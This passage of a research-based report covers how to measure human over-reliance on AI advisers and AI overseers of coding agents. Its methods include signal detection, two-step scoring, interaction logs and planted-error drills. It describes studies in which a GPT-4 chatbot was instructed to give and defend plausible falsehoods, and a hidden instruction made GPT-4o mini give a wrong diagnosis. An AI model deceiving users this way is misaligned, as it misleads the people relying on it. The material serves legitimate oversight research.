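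The calculation gives very different results for an AI overseer's passes and its blocks. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's test figures, about one pass in 6,000 and roughly 83% of blocks were wrong. If each check costs $15, reviewing every pass would pay only if a missed harmful action cost more than about $90,000, while reviewing a block would pay if a wrongful block cost more than about $18.

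It also matters whose costs are counted. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, about the price of the tests in question. Skipping the review could be cheapest for the insurer even if it was bad for patients whose claims were wrongly denied. Cigna disputes part of this, saying that the savings go to its clients and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for such denials.

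Laboratory studies avoid most of these estimates because researchers need only establish which information a person must see to verify a particular verdict. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the checks operators made with the checks needed, using the same kind of life-support simulation. Reichenbach and colleagues, summarising this study and two related ones, report that operators who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked less than those who caught it. People who had seen the aid fail in training checked more thoroughly afterwards.

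In a companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey measured the share of necessary readings that 23 engineering students opened before starting a repair. The average was 60%. The diagnostic aid was correct for the first nine faults but gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth, which 74% of the students followed. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89% of the necessary readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. More checking while the aid was right was thus associated with catching its later mistake, although the sample was small and each student faced only one false diagnosis.

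A complete check did not always reveal the error, as a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. In the larger experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 of the 88 participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and 5 of those 11 had opened everything they needed. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A convincing enough output may mislead even operators who check attentively.

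Operators can also check one function of an aid more closely without checking its other functions more closely. Half of the participants in the study by Bahner and colleagues had trained with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. They later looked up information about 19 times a minute when no alarm was showing, compared with 14 for the other participants, but they verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. This is another reason to keep separate scores for an AI overseer's passes and blocks.

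These scores count anything short of a complete check as a lapse. That was fair in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, who had warned participants to cross-check every diagnosis. At work, where nobody has time to verify everything, evaluators have to use Moray's comparison of costs to decide which omissions matter.

### Patterns in clicks and keystrokes

Liu and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the detail of what people do on screen. Their study concerns an AI adviser. They recruited 77 people from two universities to work with a chatbot built on GPT-4, which had instructions to give plausible falsehoods and defend them if challenged. There were three kinds of task, with a limit of 15 minutes for each trial:

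- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival, once with the chatbot and once without, in a moon scenario and a desert one
- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 errors inserted into the chatbot's account of it
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 false details such as wrong admission prices

For the ranking task, the over-reliance score was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. This comes close to the strict definition of over-reliance because it accounts for what people could do alone. For the other two tasks, the score was the share of inserted falsehoods that remained in the person's answer, so it also counted falsehoods the person could not have spotted.

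A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, highlighting, deletions and pauses. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the ranking task, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They merged tiny events into larger ones and cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network compressed the actions in each window into 64 numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar windows. This produced 154 clusters. Of the 54 that passed consistency tests, 18 were associated with significantly high or low over-reliance. The researchers then examined typical sequences from the clusters and identified five patterns.

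| Pattern | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting (trip) | 5 or 6 copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | 1 to 3 a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first (summary, trip) | Never appeared | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Back to the chatbot for each item, with 3 or 4 switches in ten seconds | Read the answer, then ranked many items in a row |
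| Moving and editing (summary) | Fast, coarse scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Precise cursor placement and small edits |
| Pausing before a prompt (ranking) | A long pause, then typing and deleting a question to the chatbot | Never appeared |

The last pattern is a reason not to treat slowness as care. Only nine people showed it, and they seem to have doubted the chatbot, asked it to explain itself and then accepted its answer. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". A timer would have recorded their hesitation as a check, even though they consulted only the chatbot.

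Liu and colleagues report which clusters had significantly higher or lower scores but give no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much more over-reliant the frequent copiers were. They also did not test the patterns as predictors on new people. They set some data aside but used it to help choose the clusters, keeping a cluster only if its average score in those data was within 0.15 of its average in the rest. They say they have too little data for a predictive model. Each window also starts one second after the last, so the windows overlap almost completely and a few people can supply many near-identical examples.

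The patterns therefore suggest what to log, but they can't yet support a judgement about an individual. As the researchers point out, a tight deadline or low motivation could produce the same shortcuts. Some patterns may also mean something different when the AI is an overseer. Repeated switching to the chatbot was associated with over-reliance in the ranking task, but a developer who switches repeatedly between an overseer's verdict and the code may be checking one against the other. Reading the task before consulting the AI seems more likely to mean the same thing in both settings, since it gives the operator some basis for disagreeing.

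### Eye tracking in code review

An experiment by Khojah and colleagues shows that looking at code for longer does not necessarily mean reading it more closely. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. The researchers labelled certain passages as written by an AI tool and included the prompt supposedly used. In fact, people had written all the code, and each passage was labelled for some participants but not others, so the researchers could measure the effect of the label alone.

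They recorded how long the eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between stops. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. The label increased the time people spent on one six-line passage from 15 seconds to about 20. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made little difference to very short passages and did not change the length of the jumps.

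Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent longer on it without reading it in more detail. However, 14 participants used the prompt in their review, and some of them moved back and forth between it and the code to see whether the code did what the prompt specified. This is a real check that the average length of eye jumps might not capture. The researchers had inserted faults into the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

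Labels unrelated to AI can also change how long a review takes. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students code changes marked as high or low priority. The priority label affected the students' review time and visual effort, but not whether they accepted the code. If a manager marks more tasks as urgent, review times may shift even if reviewers trust the author as much as before.

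Where people look may be more informative than how long they look overall. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Chandrika and colleagues in which reviewers who looked longer at the faulty lines found more bugs. However, an investigator can use gaze this way only after learning which lines are faulty, and in everyday work that usually becomes clear only once someone has found the bug. Knowing where code came from may also help reviewers find mistakes. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which developers who did not know that an AI was involved were more likely to overlook flaws in its logic.

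## Scoring disagreements against the right answer

Timing logs and gaze records can show that an operator examined an output, but not what the operator would have decided without the AI. The two-step protocol records that decision by having the operator judge each case before seeing the AI's answer. If the right answer is also known, it shows whether the AI's influence helped or did harm in each case. Researchers first used the protocol to study how people take advice from one another, and now use it mainly with AI advisers.

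### The basic scores

Suppose an operator judges whether each of 200 commands is safe to run, with an AI overseer's verdict as the second opinion.

- Operator and overseer are both right at first on 150 commands.
- Both are wrong on 10.
- Only the overseer is right on 30, and the operator switches to its answer on 24 of them.
- Only the operator is right on 10, and keeps that answer on 4 of them.

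The operator never changes an answer that the overseer agrees with. Working alone, the operator would have been right 80% of the time. With the overseer's verdicts, the operator's final answers are right 89% of the time. The overseer is right 90% of the time, so copying every verdict would have been slightly better.

| Score | Calculation | This operator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 190/200 = 0.95 |
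| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the operator was right | 4/10 = 0.40 |

The agreement fraction is the same as the approval rate. It measures reliance poorly, because in 160 of the 190 matching cases the operator had already reached the overseer's answer. The switch fraction excludes those cases. Neither score uses ground truth, so neither distinguishes good switches from bad ones.

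*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines the last two scores, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which take the right answer into account. Both count only cases where the operator and the AI initially disagree. When they agree from the start and the answer stands, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the operator abandons an answer that both gave, they have followed neither the AI nor their own initial judgement. The two scores need to be read together, because an operator who always switches to the AI's answer gets a perfect 1 for relative AI reliance but 0 for relative self-reliance.

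Leaving out agreements makes the scores less precise. Only 40 of the 200 commands count, and relative self-reliance is calculated from just 10 of them. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%, so the operator could be very easily swayed by bad advice or fairly resistant to it. As the AI improves, cases where only the operator is right become rarer, which widens the interval.

For numerical judgements, such as an estimate of risk, researchers use the weight of advice:

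weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If the operator puts the risk of damage at 20%, the overseer puts it at 60% and the operator settles on 50%, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it in full. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction.) The formula doesn't account for the direction of the change, so an operator who hears 60% and moves from 20% down to 10% gets a weight of 0.25, as if they had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. It also doesn't include the true risk.

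### Three views of the same outcomes

The operator's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis describe how three schools of research label each combination. The last column here adds the counts for the 200 commands.

| Operator at first | AI | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
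|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
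| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 150 |

The traditional view leaves out the operator's first answer. The appropriateness view, from Schemmer and colleagues, labels only the four rows in which the operator and the AI disagreed. Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view to study how far a technology takes over a person's decisions, for better or worse. Its labels can be confusing, because "beneficial over-reliance" means that the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one. Under this view, the overseer's influence helped in 24 cases and did harm in 6. Only two of the 22 experiments in the review use the dominance view.

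There are 16 cases of over-reliance under the traditional view and 6 under the appropriateness view, which excludes the 10 commands that both the operator and the overseer misjudged. But all 16 wrong verdicts went through, so anyone assessing the safety of the whole arrangement has to count them all. The overseer's agreement may also have discouraged the operator from rechecking some of the 10, and the scores cannot show whether it did.

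Published over-reliance rates also differ because researchers divide by different totals, so a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. This operator's over-reliance is 80% as a share of the 20 wrong verdicts, and 60% as a share of the 10 cases where only the operator was right. It is 15% by the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, which divides the 6 harmful switches by all 40 disagreements.

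### Judging the policy instead of each case

These views grade a decision by its outcome, which the operator could not know when deciding. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better.

Guo and colleagues turn the second idea into a calculation. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, so it is 0.75 for this operator, the same as the switch fraction. They compare it with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind. A person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker does, and under-relies if they follow it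 less often.

The framework then divides up the accuracy that the person has lost, using four quantities:

- the baseline, which is the accuracy of always following the AI or always following the person's first answer, whichever is better
- the rational benchmark, which is the best accuracy anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case
- the mis-reliant benchmark, which is the best accuracy anyone could expect while following the AI exactly as often as the person did
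- the person's actual accuracy.

Reliance loss is the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, and comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the mis-reliant benchmark minus actual accuracy, and comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments. The losses below are in percentage points instead, because that gap can be zero.

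The result depends on how much a case reveals about who is right. If a command reveals nothing, the best policy is to follow the overseer in all 40 disagreements, since it is right in 30 of them. The operator followed it in only 30 of the 40 and so under-relied on it, even though they accepted 6 of the 10 wrong verdicts.

At the opposite extreme, every command contains enough information to show whether the overseer's verdict is right. A rational decision-maker would then follow the overseer in the 30 cases where it is right and reject its verdict in the other 10, which is a reliance level of 0.75. The operator's reliance level was also 0.75, so the operator followed the overseer the right number of times, but not always in the right cases.

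Real work probably falls in between. Suppose 12 of the disagreements involve the company's own deployment scripts, which the operator knows well. The operator is right on 8 of these and the overseer on 4, but the overseer is right on 26 of the other 28. The operator would then do best to keep their own answer on the scripts and follow the overseer elsewhere. By that standard, the operator relies on the overseer slightly too much.

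| What the operator can tell from a case | Best reliance level | Best accuracy | Operator's level of 0.75 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is right | 1.00 | 90% | Too low | 2.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Whether it involves a deployment script | 0.70 | 92% | Slightly too high | 0.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Who is right every time | 0.75 | 95% | Correct | 0 points | 6 points |

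The negative figure in the first row means that the operator did better than the available information should allow, which can only be luck. Someone who kept their own answer in 10 of the 40 disagreements, chosen at random, would average 87.5% accuracy overall and would match or beat this operator's 89% about one time in five. The record is therefore consistent with an operator who cannot tell good verdicts from bad.

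Estimating what a case reveals is the hard part, because most cases are unique. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound for the benchmark by treating each case as if it revealed its own answer, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper bound, which can exaggerate discrimination loss because it assumes knowledge nobody could have had. They report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

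The framework can also show that an experiment left people little chance to improve on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI adviser's help. In every condition with AI predictions, participants would have done better by always following the adviser, and even the rational benchmark was only marginally better than always following it.

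### Why the definitions disagree

If the commands reveal nothing about who is right, the operator under-relied overall and also over-relied in six cases. Both can be true because the definitions measure different things. Outcome-based scores identify the cases in which the AI's influence did harm, which an investigator needs to know after an incident. Guo and colleagues' definition measures whether the operator should have followed the AI more or less often, given only what they could have known.

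The second question is better for detecting miscalibrated trust, because trust is an expectation that people form before they know the result. If the six harmful switches made the operator trust the overseer less, but no better at choosing when to refuse, three out of four extra refusals would be mistakes.

Schemmer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow whichever party is more accurate, and they intend their scores for tasks where people can spot at least some errors. They also judge the record as a whole, calling reliance appropriate only if final accuracy beats both the person's and the AI's. The operator with the 200 commands narrowly fails this test, with 89% accuracy against the overseer's 90%.

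Guo and colleagues' method can score decisions by their consequences instead of their accuracy, which can reverse the best policy when an overseer approves a command that the operator thinks is dangerous. If the overseer is right in three-quarters of such disputes, following it maximises accuracy. But if running a harmful command is more than three times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the operator should refuse every time. An operator who does so will score badly on relative AI reliance despite doing the job well.

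### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection offers another way to separate skill from willingness to accept. It needs only the catch rate *h* and the false-rejection rate *f*. The model assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the operator rejects an output when suspicion passes a certain line. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the line, measured from the midpoint between those averages:

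*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −2.33 for 1%. Operator A catches 80% of errors and rejects 1% of correct outputs, so A's sensitivity is about 3.2. Operator B has almost the same override rate but rejects 5% of both errors and correct outputs, so B's sensitivity is 0.

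An operator who trusts an AI more needs stronger grounds for suspicion before rejecting its output, which raises the criterion. An operator who lacks skill has more trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones, which lowers sensitivity. Either change could cut Operator A's catch rate from 80% to 44%, but they have opposite effects on the false-rejection rate. If the criterion rises by one standard deviation and sensitivity stays the same, the false-rejection rate falls from 1% to about 0.04%. If sensitivity falls to about 1.2 and the criterion stays the same, the false-rejection rate rises to about 9%.

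The separation is not perfect, because over-trust can also make people stop looking. If Operator A approved half of all outputs unread and judged the rest as well as before, the catch rate would be 40% and the false-rejection rate 0.5%. Measured sensitivity would fall to 2.3 although the operator had lost no skill. Records of checking can help, since they may show which outputs the operator never opened. A poor display can also lower sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether warning signs are accessible to the person from whether the person can detect them.

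Small samples can also produce a catch rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which gives a usable but rough estimate of sensitivity. It adds half a rejection to the count and one case to the total, so an operator who catches 10 errors out of 10 gets a corrected rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

### Where the line should be

A high criterion is not in itself evidence of over-trust. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best position depends on how common errors are, what each kind of mistake costs and how sensitive the person is. For an operator checking an AI with error rate *e*, it is:

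best *c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)]

Operator A's criterion is about 0.74. If 5% of outputs contain errors, and missed errors and false rejections are equally harmful, the best value is about 0.93, so Operator A is slightly too quick to reject. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, the best value is about 0, so Operator A is far too trusting. In that case, moving the criterion to 0 would raise the catch rate to about 95% and the false-rejection rate to about 6%, and would cut the total harm from mistakes by almost half.

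An operator may also need more than one criterion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an automatic classifier should use two, depending on what the classifier has reported. An operator who readily overrides an AI overseer's blocks but overrides its passes only on strong evidence may therefore be consistent.

### What people do with AI advice

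In experiments with AI advisers, people are often too reluctant to switch to the AI's answer and poor at choosing when to do so. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten data sets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own right answer 20% of the time when it was wrong.

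Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, so a positive criterion in their work means reluctance to accept advice, not reluctance to reject it. The pooled averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6. These figures cover only disagreements, so they are not comparable with Operator A's. For the 200 commands, sensitivity is about 1.0 across all verdicts but 0.6 across the disagreements alone.

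The remedy differed between the data sets. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a lot just by following it more. When judging the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped them.

Calculating sensitivity can also change how a published result is interpreted. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, before and after seeing an AI adviser's answer, and chose the reviews so that the adviser was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which means that participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Their sensitivity was therefore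 about 0.04, because they mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers, however, took the 71.9% as a sign that participants were highly able to tell when the advice was wrong.

A second group saw the words that had most influenced the adviser. Relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69.5%, so sensitivity was about 0.2. This looks like a small but real improvement, although the rise was only just statistically significant. Average trust ratings were almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

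Other explanations seem to shift the criterion instead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed more of the right advice with explanations containing examples than with explanations based on features of the case (higher relative AI reliance). They also followed more of the wrong advice than they did with no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Like accuracy, such a score can rise simply because people accept more advice, right or wrong.

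People's criterion can shift even when their accuracy does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift. This criterion measures how readily people declare a theme present, not how readily they accept the AI's advice, so the result shows that recommendations can change people's standards of evidence, but not that people trusted the AI too much.

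An AI overseer has its own threshold for rejecting an output, which affects how often an operator should overrule it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of an AI that recommended restaurants. The models caught at least 99% of planted errors, all of which were visible in the evidence. But some overseers rejected more correct recommendations when the recommending AI gave a more detailed account of its own checks. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

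## Planting known errors to measure how many an operator catches

Scoring a disagreement requires knowing the right answer, which everyday logs seldom contain. Errors may also be rare. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who reviews 200 a day sees a wrong one about once a week, and if the operator misses it, nobody may ever find out. An organisation can avoid both problems by inserting outputs it knows are wrong, without telling the operator, and recording whether the operator rejects them. The share of these planted errors that the operator rejects is a direct estimate of their catch rate.

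### Running a reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting known errors as a routine exercise, which they call a reliance drill. The drill is meant for people who take advice from an AI, but it also suits an operator who receives an AI overseer's verdicts. The planted error is then a wrong verdict, such as a "safe" label on a command that would delete shared data, or a block on a harmless command.

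Planted errors must matter without being obvious. In work where any mistake is serious, a small error is enough. Where speed also counts, a quick and roughly right answer from the AI may be better than the person's slower one, so managers must decide how bad an answer has to be before accepting it counts as a failure. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity if managers can't decide. Staff can write the errors by hand or have a language model produce them. In one example, a hidden instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4o mini name the wrong heart condition for a textbook sign and give a plausible reason.

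Planted errors may still differ from the ones an AI makes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A drill that contains only inserted mistakes therefore can't show whether operators notice omissions. Reusing errors from past incidents, with the details changed, is probably the best way to keep a drill realistic.

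Investigators then mix the errors in with ordinary work at unpredictable moments and make sure that accepting one does no damage. Hunter and colleagues describe a drill for doctors who review AI-drafted emails to patients, in which about one draft in 1,000 contains a planted medical error. The system blocks sending during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when an email is urgent. In nuclear command and control, the researchers would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

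After each drill, investigators check for unintended harm and debrief the operator. Hunter and colleagues recommend a simple warning for a first failure and a course for people who keep failing. If many operators fail, the organisation may need to redesign the decision or stop using the AI for it.

Operators also need to judge some outputs that the organisation knows to be correct, so that investigators can calculate a false-rejection rate. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

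### The control arm

To tell whether operators miss planted errors because they over-rely on the AI or because they can't spot them, investigators need a control group of comparable operators who judge the same items without the AI, in the same amount of time.

Suppose 200 operators each judge one dangerous command. Half of them see an AI overseer's wrong "safe" verdict beside it, and 45 of these 100 refuse the command. The other half, the control group, see no verdict, and 70 refuse it. The wrong verdict has lowered the catch rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 38. Operators who saw the verdict missed the danger 55% of the time, but 30 points of that would have happened anyway. Without the control group, an investigator would see only the 55% miss rate and might blame all of it on over-reliance.

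The result applies to the group. Nobody can judge the same command afresh a second time, so scoring an individual requires many items, some randomly chosen to appear without a verdict.

A single drill doesn't show what a person would have done without AI, so Hunter and colleagues describe people who fail as only "potentially" over-reliant. They also outline a trial of the drills, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI with one or two planted errors followed by feedback. If the third group relied on bad advice less than the second but scored worse overall, the drill would have made students under-rely on AI.

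### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind on a coding agent in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its AI overseer.

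The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode alone stopped 800, and testers alone stopped 6. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As Willison points out, auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed tended to be harder for people to catch too. If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, and behaved as they did in the experiment, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%.

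Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall. Airport security has rules against a similar decline. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods. But each tester saw only one planted command, so Anthropic's figures compare different people. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared.

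The experiment tests direct approval and doesn't measure trust in an AI overseer, because the testers never saw auto mode's verdicts. It also has no control group, such as developers who judge the same commands from a plain list and are told to look for danger. Testers may therefore have given some of the 910 approvals because they didn't recognise the danger, not because they weren't paying attention.

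Wauters's game offers a rough substitute. Its players knew that threats were coming, and they missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. If the testers were about as knowledgeable, most of them could have recognised a clearly dangerous command if they had read it while looking for threats. The comparison is loose because the players, commands and time pressure all differed.

Two other features of the experiment limit how far its result applies. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt a project of their own, and they may have cared less than developers do at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies of human oversight are likewise controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. Anthropic was also testing its own product to justify making it the default. The gap is so large that chance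 is unlikely to explain it (the 95% interval for the testers' catch rate is about 12% to 16%), but the choice of commands could have favoured auto mode.

### False threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors in real work for much longer. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing baggage scanners that would show security staff fictional images of items such as guns and record their responses. The technique, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, they examine the bag again without the false image.

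Airport screeners' scores on planted images show how well planted errors predict performance on real ones. They don't measure trust in AI, because the screeners are judging bags rather than an AI's outputs. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

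Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing, roughly the difference between a 79% and an 85% chance. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items. Someone who catches 90% of planted errors therefore probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones, even if scores on planted errors rank people in about the right order.

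### How many planted errors are enough

A catch rate based on a few planted errors is very imprecise. The table shows 95% Wilson confidence intervals for an operator who catches 80% of the planted errors.

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |

If two operators each catch 70% of errors in the long run and each is tested on 20 planted errors, their scores will differ by four or more in over a fifth of such comparisons. A result of 16 for one operator and 12 for the other is therefore weak evidence that the first is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60%, investigators need about 80 planted errors per operator. They need about 290 per operator if the rates are 80% and 70%.

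The airport data lead to similar numbers by another route. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, which is the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Testing specialists suggest a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. On average, screeners had to see 125 planted images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability:

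*k·r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*]

With 20 images instead of 125 (a ratio of 0.16), the formula gives a reliability of about 0.27, so nearly three-quarters of the variation between screeners' scores would be noise.

Easy errors make scores less reliable, because nearly everyone catches them and the scores bunch together at the top. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied 333 screeners of cabin baggage who found almost all the planted images. Even with seven months of data, the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, who had harder images, it was 0.70 after one month. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw.

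Investigators can estimate a team's catch rate much sooner than a single operator's. Planting ten errors for each of 20 operators gives 200 in all, which is enough for a useful estimate, though the interval should be somewhat wider than for 200 independent trials because some operators catch more errors than others.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Planting more errors gives a more precise score, but it can also raise the score, because people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport scanning and found that detection fell steeply as items became rarer. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super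 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average. It is also uncertain how far results from searching pictures apply to reading commands.

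The best criterion for flagging an error rises as errors become rarer, so a low catch rate for very rare errors may be reasonable if those errors do little harm. It is a serious problem if one of them could wipe a database.

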